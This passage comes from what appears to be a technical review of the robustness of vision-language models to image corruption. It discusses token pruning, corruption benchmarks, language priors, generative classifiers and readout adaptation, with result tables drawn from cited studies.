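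Their overlap measure gives low scores to patches that lie entirely inside large objects. It divides the area that the patch and the box share by the total area they cover, which for a patch inside the box is just the patch's area divided by the box's area. One influential token counted as poorly placed because its overlap was 0.049, but a patch in the middle of an object 20 times its size would score about the same. Other influential tokens had no overlap at all, so some evidence probably does come from the surroundings.

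Training can teach a model to use such context for repair. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, Parikh, Fein-Ashley and colleagues (2026) added noise to some image tokens during training and masked others. The language model had to recover the clean features at an intermediate layer, where each token's state also reflects earlier tokens. They tested the method on three types of VLM. Under common corruptions of moderate and high severity, models trained this way were more accurate than the baselines and lost less accuracy. This fits the conclusion that the damage has to be repaired token by token with context from the rest of the image, and suggests that ordinary training leaves this ability underdeveloped.

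### Fewer tokens under corruption

The most direct test of the distributed-cues explanation is to remove image tokens and see whether corruption then does more harm. Engineers already remove image tokens to make VLMs faster, usually by ranking them and keeping the highest-ranked.

At first sight, the results seem to support the explanation. In *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL whether certain objects were present in an image, and added random noise that changed each pixel by at most 16 or 32 of 255 brightness levels. They kept between 100% and 10% of the image tokens after the language model's second layer. The fewer tokens they kept, the more the noise reduced accuracy.

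However, the ranking was the main cause. When Zhang and colleagues kept the noisy tokens at the positions that ranked highest in the clean image, accuracy returned almost to its clean level. A few slightly noisy tokens were therefore enough if they were the right ones. A model that keeps all its tokens does not have to choose among them before it answers, so the full set helps more by avoiding bad selection than by averaging out errors.

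Results differ under stronger corruption. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (Rossigneux, Kucher and colleagues, 2026) cuts LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens to 144, 50 or 16 with four selection methods. It tests them on MM-Vet, a set of open-ended questions whose answers a language model marks. The table gives the four methods' average score out of 100 and the share of the clean score that remains.

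| Images | 16 tokens | 50 tokens | 144 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 23.8 | 29.1 | 32.1 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 22.7 (95%) | 26.1 (90%) | 29.6 (92%) |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 1 | 19.7 (83%) | 22.3 (77%) | 25.3 (79%) |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 2 | 15.6 (66%) | 18.7 (64%) | 19.2 (60%) |
| Half of all pixels black or white | 19.4 (82%) | 21.3 (73%) | 22.1 (69%) |

More tokens gave higher scores on both clean and noisy images, but the share of the clean score kept under noise did not grow with the number of tokens. If averaging over tokens were the main protection, a model with 144 tokens should keep a clearly larger share than one with 16. A floor on the scores could explain part of the pattern, since all three settings scored between 14 and 16 at σ = 3, perhaps what the model gets with no usable picture. Subtracting an assumed floor of 13 points changes the shares at σ = 1 to 62%, 58%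 and 65%, which still show no clear trend. Rossigneux and colleagues did not test the full 576 tokens under noise, so a benefit could still appear at several hundred tokens.

Redundancy does show up in Rossigneux and colleagues' results under mild noise. At σ = 0.1, noise replaced 87% of the 15 tokens that one selection method ranked highest, yet its score with 16 tokens went from 21.1 to 21.8. They attribute this to the similarity of neighbouring patches, which often lets a token substitute for the one next to it.

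Which image tokens a model keeps can matter a lot under corruption. *HAP* (2026), which presents a method for pruning image tokens, tests four such methods with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on Saxena and colleagues' corruption benchmark. Each method cut computation by more than half, and the pruned models kept 82.0%, 93.8%, 94.8% and 97.2% of the unpruned model's score. The four methods used almost the same amount of computation, so the gap in scores probably comes mainly from which tokens they kept.

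## Do language and generative training help?

Having many image tokens explains little of a VLM's stability, so its training may matter more. Researchers make three separate claims linking language and generative training to stability.

One claim is that language supervision teaches features tied to meaning. Captions describe content such as dogs and beaches and seldom mention grain or focus, so a model trained on them may learn to represent the content and ignore image quality. If so, a VLM should keep most of its accuracy under any corruption that leaves the content recognisable to a person. Tests with matched training data found no such benefit from captions under natural distribution shifts, but they did not cover blur or noise.

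Another claim is that the language model fills gaps from context. When blur hides the oven in a kitchen, the visible sink and the wording of the question may still suggest it. If so, VLMs should lose the least accuracy on questions whose context narrows down the answer, and lose less when they reason before answering. When they are wrong, they should tend to name common things.

The third claim is that generative training reduces reliance on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. A model that has to generate the whole image cannot rely on the easiest cue alone, so it should cope better when that cue changes, provided that its training makes it account for the image.

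### Altered appearance and displaced pixels

VLM-RobustBench broadly tests the first claim. Saxena and colleagues ran 11 VLMs with 4 to 30 billion parameters on clean images and in 133 corrupted settings, made up of 42 corruption types at three severities and seven simple changes such as flipping the picture or inverting its colours. The 869 questions from MMBench mostly depend on what the image shows, while the 532 from MMMU-Pro pose specialist problems with ten possible answers. The main results come from nine models that answered directly.

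At the lowest severity, MMBench scores fell by at most one point in 304 of the 378 combinations of model and corruption. The table shows the average loss in points for two families of three models each.

| Corruption | Qwen3-VL: low, medium, high | InternVL3.5: low, medium, high |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 |
| Shot noise | 0.6, 2.2, 5.1 | 3.3, 6.0, 12.4 |
| Pixelation | 0.2, 0.4, 6.1 | 0.6, 1.6, 13.0 |
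| Glass blur (swaps nearby pixels) | 7.0, 5.6, 4.1 | 9.8, 8.3, 7.1 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6, 4.7, 10.9 | 1.6, 7.2, 13.4 |
| Elastic distortion (warps small regions) | 0.8, 6.0, 25.3 | 0.8, 7.9, 26.3 |
| Upsampling (computes new pixels between old ones) | 2.3, 13.1, 28.7 | 3.8, 17.6, 30.6 |

Upsampling at high severity was the worst of the 133 settings for all nine models on MMBench, lowering their scores by 26 to 34 points. How bad an image looks does not reliably predict how much a model's performance drops, as the earlier comparison of mild glass blur with strong darkening showed. Qwen3-VL-8B went from right to wrong on 1.6% of the questions under the strongest JPEG compression, 11.7% under the mildest glass blur and 36.3% under the strongest upsampling.

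Saxena and colleagues call current VLMs "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They mean that the models still recognise things when a corruption changes brightness, adds noise or compresses the file, because objects and edges stay in place. The models fail when a corruption moves pixels relative to their neighbours. The paper suggests, but does not test, that the Vision Transformer's patches are the cause. The transformer's first layer multiplies the pixels of each patch by fixed weights, and darkening a patch leaves its pattern intact, while glass blur and warping change it.

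Some of their data do not fit this explanation. Glass blur did less harm as its severity rose, although stronger shuffling should disturb the patches more. Strong downsampling lowered scores by 5 to 10 points, depending on the family, while strong upsampling lowered them by about 30 in every family, so resampling artefacts alone cannot be the cause.

The models also did not tolerate every change of appearance. Strong shot noise lowered the scores of Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 by 5 to 6 points, and those of InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 by 12 to 13. Inverting the colours, which moves no pixels, lowered scores by 10.1 points. Part of that drop is probably due to inversion changing the correct answers to questions about colour, rather than to a failure of vision. The same applies to turning the picture upside down (10.3 points) and mirroring it (6.9 points), which change the correct answers to questions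 about position.

The description "semantically strong" also overstates the evidence. Questions about relations between people and relations in nature depend on meaning, yet they were among the five MMBench categories with the largest losses, at about 4.5 points each. Questions about picture style and comparisons of attributes lost about 5.3. The benchmark shows which corruptions VLMs tolerate, but it includes no small classifier to compare them with.

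### Shape and texture

A model that recognised things by meaning would presumably rely on shape, since a dog keeps its outline in a grainy photograph. In *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that corruptions disturb shape and texture differently and so cause different mistakes. A VLM shown a corrupted photograph of a dog may answer "wolf", which has a similar shape, or "bear", which has a similar texture. Blaming such failures mainly on poor use of the image and on language priors, they say, overlooks the differences between corruptions.

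Their correction method, ST-CD, also shows the VLM an edge drawing, which keeps the shape, and a jigsaw of the image, which keeps the texture. It uses the answers for these to correct the answer for the original image. It needs no training and improved accuracy on several models. Qiu and colleagues also combined pairs of corruptions. Without the correction, LLaVA-1.5 recognised 49.5% of objects under noise followed by blur, but only 25.1% under what appears to be the reverse order. Blurring a noisy picture probably smooths out some of the noise.

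Other evidence suggests that vision encoders favour texture. *SDCD* (Li, 2026) attributes some of the objects that VLMs hallucinate to encoders that behave like a bag of patches, relying on the texture within each patch more than the geometry of the whole image. This is consistent with Chandhok and colleagues' tests, in which shuffling image tiles reduced LLaVA-1.5's performance only slightly. "Spatially fragile" therefore should not be taken to mean that VLMs depend on where objects are in the image. The mildest glass blur leaves every object in place and moves pixels only within small neighbourhoods.

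Which corruptions hurt also depends on the question. Usama, Asim and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions*, tested LLaVA-1.5 on corrupted versions of two question sets. Reading text suffered most from defocus blur and snow. Reasoning about objects suffered most from frost and impulse noise, and least from motion blur and brightness changes. They attribute this to transformers relying more on low frequencies, meaning broad areas of light and dark, than on fine detail. Blur removes fine detail, which matters more for reading a word than for recognising a sofa. On this account, a VLM can tolerate blur without using meaning to recognise anything, as long as the question needs only coarse features.

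### Broad categories and species

Recognising that an animal is a bird is much easier than naming its species. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, using about a million questions on 280,000 images. InternVL3 correctly answered 99.8% of multiple-choice questions about broad classes, such as bird or insect. It correctly answered 90.8% of those about genera, such as albatross or gull, and 61.2% of those about species within one genus, such as the black-footed and Laysan albatrosses. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-flash also became less accurate as the categories narrowed.

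They then added blur and noise. For each VLM under the strongest Gaussian blur, the table compares a linear probe on the model's visual features with the model's answers to multiple-choice questions.

| Images and model | Probe, clean → blurred | Loss | Written answer, clean → blurred | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Qwen2.5-VL | 85.6% → 70.5% | 15.2 | 74.0% → 64.3% | 9.8 |
| Birds, InternVL3 | 69.4% → 40.0% | 29.4 | 61.2% → 55.5% | 5.7 |
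| Dogs, Qwen2.5-VL | 79.1% → 55.5% | 23.6 | 96.7% → 82.9% | 13.9 |
| Dogs, InternVL3 | 73.9% → 43.0% | 30.9 | 93.1% → 78.6% | 14.5 |
| Aircraft, Qwen2.5-VL | 62.1% → 55.1% | 7.0 | 94.8% → 80.8% | 14.0 |
| Aircraft, InternVL3 | 45.4% → 35.0% | 10.4 | 85.5% → 75.5% | 10.0 |

On birds and dogs, the written answers lost far fewer points than the probe. On aircraft, they lost about as many points as the probe or twice as many. However, the probe had to choose among all 100 to 200 classes, while the written answers were to multiple-choice questions that each listed a few related options. A model that can no longer tell 120 dog breeds apart may still pick the right one from a few. On the probit scale, Qwen2.5-VL's written answers about dogs lost more than the probe (0.89 against 0.67).

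Some of the stability also comes from poor performance on clear photographs, which leaves little accuracy to lose. InternVL3's accuracy on yes/no questions about bird species fell only from 62.5% to 61.9% under the same blur, but guessing would score 50%, so the model could hardly tell the species apart even without blur.

### Why VLMs classified worse than their own encoders

In 2024, a VLM's written answers reflected far less than its features contained, even for clean images. Zhang, Unell and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5 with its own CLIP encoder, used zero-shot. With the class list in its prompt, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 named 10.2% of flowers correctly, against 76.0% for the encoder. The figures were 62.1% and 95.8% for everyday objects, and 0.0% and 77.5% for car models.

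Rewording the prompt changed ImageNet accuracy by about 3 points at most. Shorter lists of classes narrowed the gap from 46 points with 100 classes to 6 points with two, but never closed it. The language model's last layer retained most of the information, since a linear probe on it reached 77.1% on ImageNet, compared with 85.2% for a linear head on the encoder. Training the model to write labels as text was not an obstacle, since LLaVA-1.5 reached 85.7% when only its projector was trained this way.

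The main cause was the training data. LLaVA-1.5 correctly classified 82.7% of images from ImageNet classes that its training text mentioned more than 10,000 times, but only 3.0% from classes mentioned fewer than 10 times. The encoder's accuracy showed no such relation. Training LLaVA-1.5 on captions that named the class worked almost as well as training it on classification labels, with 92.0% accuracy on flowers for captions and 97.6% for labels. Language supervision therefore teaches a model to link an image to a meaning mainly when the text names that meaning often enough.

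Newer VLMs answer much more accurately. On Yu and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, LLaVA-1.5 identified 58.8% of the aircraft and 68.8% of the dogs correctly, while Qwen2.5-VL identified 94.8% and 96.7%. For specialised subjects, a wide gap remains between what a probe can read from a model's features and what the model answers. On aerial images of aircraft, a probe on Qwen3-VL's features reached 96.0% accuracy, while the model's multiple-choice answers reached 71.3%. Yu and colleagues attribute this gap to how rarely such concepts appear in the training data.

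The captions that connect images with language are often too coarse. One caption in Yu and colleagues' analysis describes a photograph as "a small brown bird drinking water from a puddle" without naming the species. They found that the standard step that aligns LLaVA's visual features with text lowered a probe's accuracy by 3.4 points on average across five sets of fine-grained images. Captions that named the exact category recovered part of this loss.

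Mixing fine-grained examples into the general training data also worked. InternVL trained on this mixture named 83.8% of bird species and scored 65.0% on a general test about diagrams, almost the same as without the fine-grained examples. When the fine-grained training came after the general training instead, its diagram score fell to 48.7%.

### Does the language model repair missing evidence?

Saxena and colleagues ran the nine models without images, which lets us check the claim about context. The models still answered about 41% of MMBench questions and 24% of MMMU-Pro questions correctly. Guessing among ten options on MMMU-Pro would give 10%. Including the image raised accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro.

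Corruption removed a larger share of the image's contribution to the score on MMMU-Pro than on MMBench. At the highest severity, the average relative corruption error was 13.0% on MMMU-Pro and 9.7% on MMBench. If context compensated for corruption, the share should have been smaller on MMMU-Pro, where the models get two thirds of their score without the image. Scores fell by fewer points on MMMU-Pro because the image contributed less to them. The strongest zoom blur removed 77.6% of that contribution.

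The MMMU-Pro figures are noisy. The published accuracies are all multiples of about 0.31 points, which fits a total of 324 questions, not 532. Seeing the image raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy by only 7.1 points, or 23 questions if the total is 324, and the model scored slightly higher on corrupted images than on clean ones.

Reasoning before answering should also help if language can compensate for poor vision. Saxena and colleagues tested this with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and with "thinking" versions of two models. The table gives clean accuracy and the average loss over the 133 settings. For direct answers, the loss is each model's visual gain multiplied by its average relative corruption error.

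| Model and mode | MMBench, clean | Average loss | MMMU-Pro, clean | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, direct | 88.4% | 1.9 | 31.5% | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, step by step | 86.9% | 2.5 | 32.1% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, thinking | 89.3% | 1.8 | 43.5% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, direct | 90.2% | 2.5 | 35.2% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, step by step | 89.6% | 3.2 | 42.0% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking | 91.1% | 3.0 | 50.0% | 3.8 |

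Reasoning mostly increased the accuracy lost to corruption. Under the strongest upsampling, Qwen3-VL-8B lost 23.1 points on MMMU-Pro when thinking, compared with 8.9 when answering directly. A likely explanation is that reasoning uses more of the information in the image, so corruption removes more of what the answer depends on. Thinking still gave higher accuracy on corrupted MMMU-Pro images, averaging about 46% compared with 35% for direct answers.

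Guesses from context can also be wrong. According to *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023), distorted images make VLMs rely more on language priors, and the objects they then invent tend to be those that occur most often in the dataset. The paper's method, VCD, uses this as a correction. It runs the model on the image and on a copy with added noise, and combines the scores s and s′ that each possible next word receives:

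s_new = (1 + α)·s − α·s′,

where α sets the strength of the correction. A word that remains likely after noise has ruined the picture loses score, because its support came largely from the language prior.

Subtracting the prior also tests the claim about context, because it should lower accuracy on damaged images if the prior helps a VLM to read them. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, subtraction raised accuracy instead. On photographs with two corruptions at once, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 45.5% to 54.3% with VCD, and to 57.3% with ST-CD. On compressed images, VCD raised accuracy from 62.7% to 73.5%. Part of the gain may have come from less random word choice, which subtraction tends to produce. The researchers fixed a random seed, which suggests that the models sampled words in proportion to their probability. But Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit on clean ImageNet images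 with a method that ranks the class names directly rather than sampling words. Accounting for the probability of each class name without the image raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 35.3% to 47.6%.

Text can outweigh even a clear image. When Yu and colleagues added a false hint about the species to their yes/no questions about birds, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 28.7%, whereas the strongest blur lowered it only to 65.6%. On yes/no questions about everyday objects, a false hint reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 50.8%. A language model can thus supply an answer when the image is weak, but misleading text can make that answer wrong.

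### Classifying by generating

The claim about shortcuts comes largely from a different kind of model. An ordinary classifier is discriminative, which means that it learns p(y | x), the probability of class y given image x. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the image given the class, and chooses the class that maximises

p(x | y) p(y).

By Bayes' rule this is also the most probable class given the image, because p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x), and p(x) is the same for every class.

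*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) builds generative classifiers from diffusion models. The method adds random noise to an image, and the network predicts that noise once for each class, as if the image belonged to that class. This is repeated with many noise samples, and the class with the smallest average error is chosen. With 100 noise samples per class, as in most of the paper's image tests, sorting one photograph into 1,000 classes would take 100,000 passes through the network.

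They compared these models with ordinary classifiers on five natural shifts, training every model from scratch. In CelebA, for example, the task is to recognise blond hair, but few men in the training photographs are blond, so a classifier can learn to use gender as a shortcut. The shifted score is accuracy on the worst-performing group, except for Camelyon, where it is accuracy on tissue scans from a new hospital.

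| Dataset | Ordinary classifier, familiar → shifted | Best discriminative method, shifted | Generative classifier, familiar → shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (bird type) | 88.8% → 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% → 79.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4% → 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% → 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue scans) | 95.2% → 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% → 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% → 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% → 35.8% |
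| CivilComments (online comments) | 90.6% → 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% → 61.4% |

The generative classifier had the highest score on shifted data in all five datasets, though its lead on CelebA was only half a point. On CelebA and CivilComments, and possibly Camelyon, it also showed effective robustness, meaning it did better on shifted data than its accuracy on familiar data would predict. On Waterbirds and FMoW, its higher accuracy on shifted data was in line with its higher accuracy on familiar data. Larger discriminative networks did not close the gap.

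Li and colleagues explain the result by the signal that training provides. Once a discriminative model can classify most examples confidently with the shortcut, its error on them is close to zero, which leaves little signal for learning anything else. A generative model can always describe the input better, so it keeps learning. Their measurements on CivilComments fit this account. Training updates from examples where the shortcut works soon shrank towards zero for the discriminative model but not for the generative model.

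None of the five datasets tests blur, noise or compression. Li and colleagues mention earlier work in which large pretrained generative models were more robust to artificial corruptions and relied more on shape. They caution that this may be due to extra training data or, for diffusion models, to training on noisy images.

A simplified simulation by Li and colleagues also gives reason to doubt that generative training protects against corruption in general. They used linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that describes each class by a normal distribution. In their data, a shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time, and another feature separated the classes almost perfectly. The method needed as few as 16 examples to learn to ignore the shortcut. But when they made the reliable feature noisier, the method did worse than an ordinary linear classifier.

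When features are uncorrelated, this method chooses the same weights as the fragile head in the earlier shape-and-texture example, which relied mainly on texture and failed when blur shifted the texture feature. A generative classifier favours features that predict the label consistently in its training data. This helps it avoid a shortcut that already fails on some training examples, but sharp photographs don't show how blur changes texture.

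### Why the result does not carry over to VLMs

A VLM generates text, and the image is only an input. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, it models p(y_t | y_<t, x), the probability of the next piece of text y_t given the earlier text and the image x. Its training minimises

−Σ_t log p(y_t | y_<t, x),

which contains no term for the probability of the image itself. If one cue is enough to predict the words, the loss gives the model no reason to represent anything else in the picture. Long captions require more of the image than short answers do, but only the parts that the caption mentions. Li and colleagues count the usual way of answering questions with a language model, predicting y from x, as discriminative.

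In one experiment, they trained the same kind of language model on CivilComments in three ways and found that generation helps only in the right direction.

| What the model learned | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| The class, given the comment | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| The comment, then the class | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| The comment, given the class | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Learning to generate the comments made no difference when the class came after them. A VLM also receives the image before it produces the answer, and it isn't even trained to generate the image. The experiment used only one text dataset, but it is evidence against the idea that a model becomes robust simply because it generates something.

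Using a VLM as a generative classifier requires the probability of the image given each possible answer. Some newer models that generate both images and text might provide this, but they handle fine categories poorly. Yu and colleagues prompted one of them, BAGEL, to generate images of named bird species. A probe on its features classified 82.4% of real bird photographs correctly, but only 36.6% of BAGEL's generated images. A model that generates poor images can still classify well, because it only needs to assign the image a higher probability under the right class than under the others. Li and colleagues' classifier reached 90% accuracy on CelebA while the faces it generated still had obvious flaws.

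## Which experiments separate the explanations?

Most comparisons between VLMs and small classifiers change several things at once. A cleaner experiment changes only one part of the system, because the explanations then predict different results.

The table covers a VLM that loses less accuracy under corruption than a linear head on the same encoder. It shows how the VLM's accuracy loss should respond to each change if only one explanation were true. The last row instead gives the VLM's accuracy without an image.

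| Change | Insensitivity to the image | Broad pretraining data | Fragile heads | Evidence spread over tokens | Language or generative training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder: pretrained on narrower data | Same loss | Larger loss | Same loss | Same loss | Larger loss if it learned without text |
| Readout: a head trained on clean images replaces the language model | Larger loss | Same loss | Larger loss | Same loss if the head reads every token | Larger loss |
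| Training data for the readout: corrupted copies added | Same loss | Same loss | The head catches up with the VLM | Same loss | Same loss |
| Image tokens: fewer | Same loss | Same loss | Same loss | Larger loss | Same loss |
| Prompt or language model: less context, or a weaker model | Changes with the default answer | Same loss | Same loss | Same loss | Larger loss |
| Image: none | Accuracy hardly falls | Falls to guessing | Falls to guessing | Falls to guessing | Falls to guessing unless the question gives context |

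Replacing the language model with a head cannot distinguish between three of the explanations, because they predict the same result. This limits what we can conclude from Chandhok and colleagues' comparison of probes and written answers. To tell the three apart, we also need to train the head on corrupted copies of the images, vary the language model, and remove the image.

### Many VLMs on a few encoders

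*VLM Robustness*, a set of research notes posted online in 2025, is the broadest attempt to change one part at a time. It tested over 60 VLMs and over 60 vision encoders on ImageNet and on natural shifts derived from it. Each question showed a photograph and five class names. Most models were nearly perfect when the wrong options were chosen at random, so the researchers picked wrong options that were close to the right one in ImageNet's class hierarchy, or that looked similar according to DINOv3. Both methods gave similar results.

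Clean and shifted accuracy were linearly related on the probit scale, both for VLMs and for encoders. The VLMs were closer on average to the line where the two accuracies are equal, so they had higher effective robustness.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt (two versions for CLIP models, three for VLMs) | Same line |
| Amount of instruction data (questions with answers) | 1,000 training steps were enough to reach the VLM line |
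| CLIP trained on the VLMs' instruction data, or jointly with a VLM | No gain |
| Different language models, one of them apparently trained from random weights | Same line |
| Smaller images, or one padded image instead of several tiles | Lower accuracy, same line |
| One summary token instead of the patch tokens | No loss of robustness |
| Compressed image tokens | Possibly less robust |
| Contrastive training on patch tokens | No gain |
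| Different encoder | VLMs with SigLIP more robust than VLMs with CLIP |

Changing the prompt or the language model did not affect the line, which counts against the idea that the language model fills gaps from its knowledge. If one language model did start from random weights, even pretraining on text was unnecessary. Changing the encoder did affect the line. VLMs with an encoder pretrained separately on web data were also more robust than those that learned vision and language together. This fits the explanation from pretraining data, but SigLIP and CLIP differ in their training loss as well as their data.

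The results for image tokens are harder to reconcile. If compressing an image to a single summary token does no harm, milder compression should do none either. Perhaps some compression methods discard useful features, while the summary token, which is trained in CLIP to represent the whole image, keeps what is needed to name an object. The summary-token result does not support the idea that VLMs owe their robustness to the number of tokens.

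To test the generative objective, the researchers converted a LLaVA-1.5 model with a SigLIP encoder into a contrastive one. They used the final vector of the language model as an embedding and trained it to match the embedding of the right text. They did this with two kinds of data:

- Questions and answers: the model received the image together with a question, and the matching text was the answer. It landed on the VLM line.
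- Captions: the model received the image alone, and the matching text was its caption. It landed on the CLIP line.

Both versions had the same architecture and contrastive loss, so generating text does not explain the higher line. But they differed in their training texts and in whether a question accompanied the image. Training one version with questions and then testing it without them, or adding a generic question to every caption, would show which difference matters.

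### Does the question select the evidence?

*VLM Robustness* explains this by question-guided evidence selection. Training on questions teaches the readout to use the parts of the features that answer the question, which are more likely than background cues to remain valid on shifted images. A caption describes everything in the picture, so it gives no such guidance.

The notes express this in a model with two classes and a linear readout on frozen features. The model assumes that the features of each class vary equally in all directions. If z is the probit of accuracy, then

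z_shifted ≈ S · z_clean,

S = (cos(θ_shifted, θ_train) · r_shifted) / (cos(θ_clean, θ_train) · r_clean).

Here θ is the direction that separates the classes in the training, clean or shifted data, and r is the signal-to-noise ratio, the distance between the classes relative to the spread of the features. The amount of training data cancels out, so readouts trained on the same kind of data lie on one line.

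Suppose r is the same for clean and shifted images. If the caption-trained direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the clean direction and 0.5 with the shifted one, the slope is 0.5/0.8 ≈ 0.63. If training on questions turns the direction so that the cosines become 0.75 and 0.6, the slope is 0.8. At 90% clean accuracy, the caption-trained readout would classify 79% of the shifted images correctly, and the question-trained readout 85%.

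The derivation shows that question training helps if it improves this ratio of cosines, but it doesn't show that question training improves the ratio. The notes contain no measurements of the angles, and without them the model is more a description of the result than an explanation.

If a corruption adds noise equally in all directions and leaves the direction that separates the classes unchanged, the two cosines are equal for every readout, and every readout has a slope of r_shifted/r_clean. In that case, selecting better evidence would give a VLM no advantage over a head. Selecting better evidence could help only if the corruption changed the separating direction, as it might by erasing texture and leaving shape.

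Clean images also provide evidence that questions matter. In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, Li, Koh and Du (2024) kept CLIP's encoder frozen and changed what followed it. The task was to tell whether one object was to the left or right of another, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 49.0% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on LLaVA-1.5's data | 50.5% |
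| CLIP with patch tokens and their positions | 54.9% |
| The same, with a stronger text encoder | 50.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained with LoRA | 84.5% |
| The same, with only the summary token | 44.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 as a contrastive model, question in the prompt | 97.1% |
| The same, without the question | 49.5% |

CLIP's encoder keeps information about position that CLIP itself does not use. More data or a better text encoder was not enough to make CLIP use it. The contrastive version of LLaVA-1.5 succeeded without generating any text, but only when it received the question. Li and colleagues suggest that the question changes the weight of each image token according to the task.

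The summary token was useless for the left/right questions Li and colleagues asked, although it did no harm in *VLM Robustness*. The tasks probably explain the difference. One vector can record that a picture contains a dog and a table, but CLIP's summary token does not seem to record which is on the left. The details needed to answer left/right questions may also survive blur or noise, and Li and colleagues tested neither kind of corruption. Their results show that a readout can recover more from an encoder than CLIP does. This is a reason to expect higher accuracy, but not necessarily a smaller drop in accuracy under corruption.

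### How far the 2025 notes can be trusted

*VLM Robustness* covers only natural shifts, and conclusions about natural shifts have not always held for corruption. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, CLIP did worse than standard classifiers on both ImageNet-C and Stylized ImageNet, which replaces the texture of photographs with that of paintings. Better prompts did not help on either set.

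The notes also contain almost no numerical results. They describe most ablations briefly, without accuracies or slopes, so a reader cannot judge how large the VLMs' advantage is or whether a small departure from the line would have been visible. The only accuracies listed are for two small models used to choose the sample size. With 5,000 questions, SmolVLM scored 86.7% and SmolVLM2 93.7% on ImageNet.

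Guessing on multiple-choice questions with five options can also look like robustness. As an invented example, suppose that ordinary encoders follow a probit line through two points. The first is guessing, with 20% accuracy on both clean and shifted images, and the second is an encoder with 90% on clean images and 70% on shifted ones. A VLM would match the second, but it misreads the answer format on a fifth of the questions and guesses on those. It then scores 76% on clean images and 60% on shifted ones. The line predicts 56% on shifted images for a model with 76% clean accuracy, so guessing alone gives the VLM 4 points of effective robustness.

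The difficulty of the answer options also affects which model is more accurate. Tu and colleagues compared CLIP with LLaVA models that use the same vision encoder on ImageNet-D, a set of synthetic pictures of objects with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials. LLaVA was substantially better when the list of categories was hard for CLIP, but no better and sometimes slightly worse when the list was easy for CLIP. Part of that gain could come from the choice of lists, since a list that is hard for CLIP puts it at a disadvantage.

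In the same comparison, LLaVA was consistently more accurate with the language model Vicuna than with Mistral. This does not contradict *VLM Robustness*, because a better language model can raise clean and shifted accuracy together, moving a VLM along the line that relates them. Accuracy and robustness therefore need separate tests.

### Repaired features and adapted readouts

In *Beyond Feature Fidelity*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested corruption using a readout trained on clean images. They gave the readout either the corrupted image's features unchanged or features that a small network had tried to repair. In each case, they tested the readout both frozen and after further training.

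All systems used DINOv3 as the encoder, and the language models never changed. The readout, a two-layer network with about 20 million parameters, turned DINOv3's 576 image tokens into the tokens that an existing VLM expects. Zhu and colleagues trained it on 72,140 clean images to reproduce the tokens from the VLM's own encoder, without any questions or answers. They then adapted it with up to 750 more training steps on clean and corrupted versions of 7,691 images, always with the clean image's tokens as the target.

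The experiments covered four VLMs and nine benchmarks, with images corrupted by Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression, overexposure or underexposure. Each score averages results on clean, moderately corrupted and heavily corrupted images. The table shows LLaVA-1.5's scores on four of the benchmarks: two with general questions about photographs, one on whether an object is present (POPE), and one on counting (TallyQA).

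| Features | Readout | GQA | VQAv2 | POPE | TallyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | Frozen | 58.99 | 65.45 | 82.42 | 54.00 |
| Repaired | Frozen | 58.82 | 64.62 | 80.91 | 49.01 |
| Unrepaired | Adapted | 59.74 | 66.71 | 82.47 | 55.29 |
| Repaired | Adapted | 59.67 | 66.53 | 82.18 | 54.74 |

Repairing the features while keeping the readout frozen raised the score in only 6 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Once the features were repaired, adapting the readout helped in 33. But repair followed by adaptation beat adaptation alone in only 10. A readout adapted to damaged features seems to need no separate repair. This agrees with Piórczyński and colleagues, who found that matching feature statistics restored a linear probe's accuracy but not a VLM's answers.

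The gains from adaptation are small. For LLaVA-1.5 on GQA, adapting to repaired features added 0.85 points (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.14), and adapting to unrepaired features added 0.75 (0.53 to 0.96). Much of the gain on repaired features came from extra training. When Zhu and colleagues adapted the readout to repaired clean images alone, with the same number of steps, the GQA score rose by 0.53 points, so only the remaining 0.32 can be due to the corrupted examples. They ran this control only with repaired features, so it is unclear how much of the 0.75-point gain comes from longer training.

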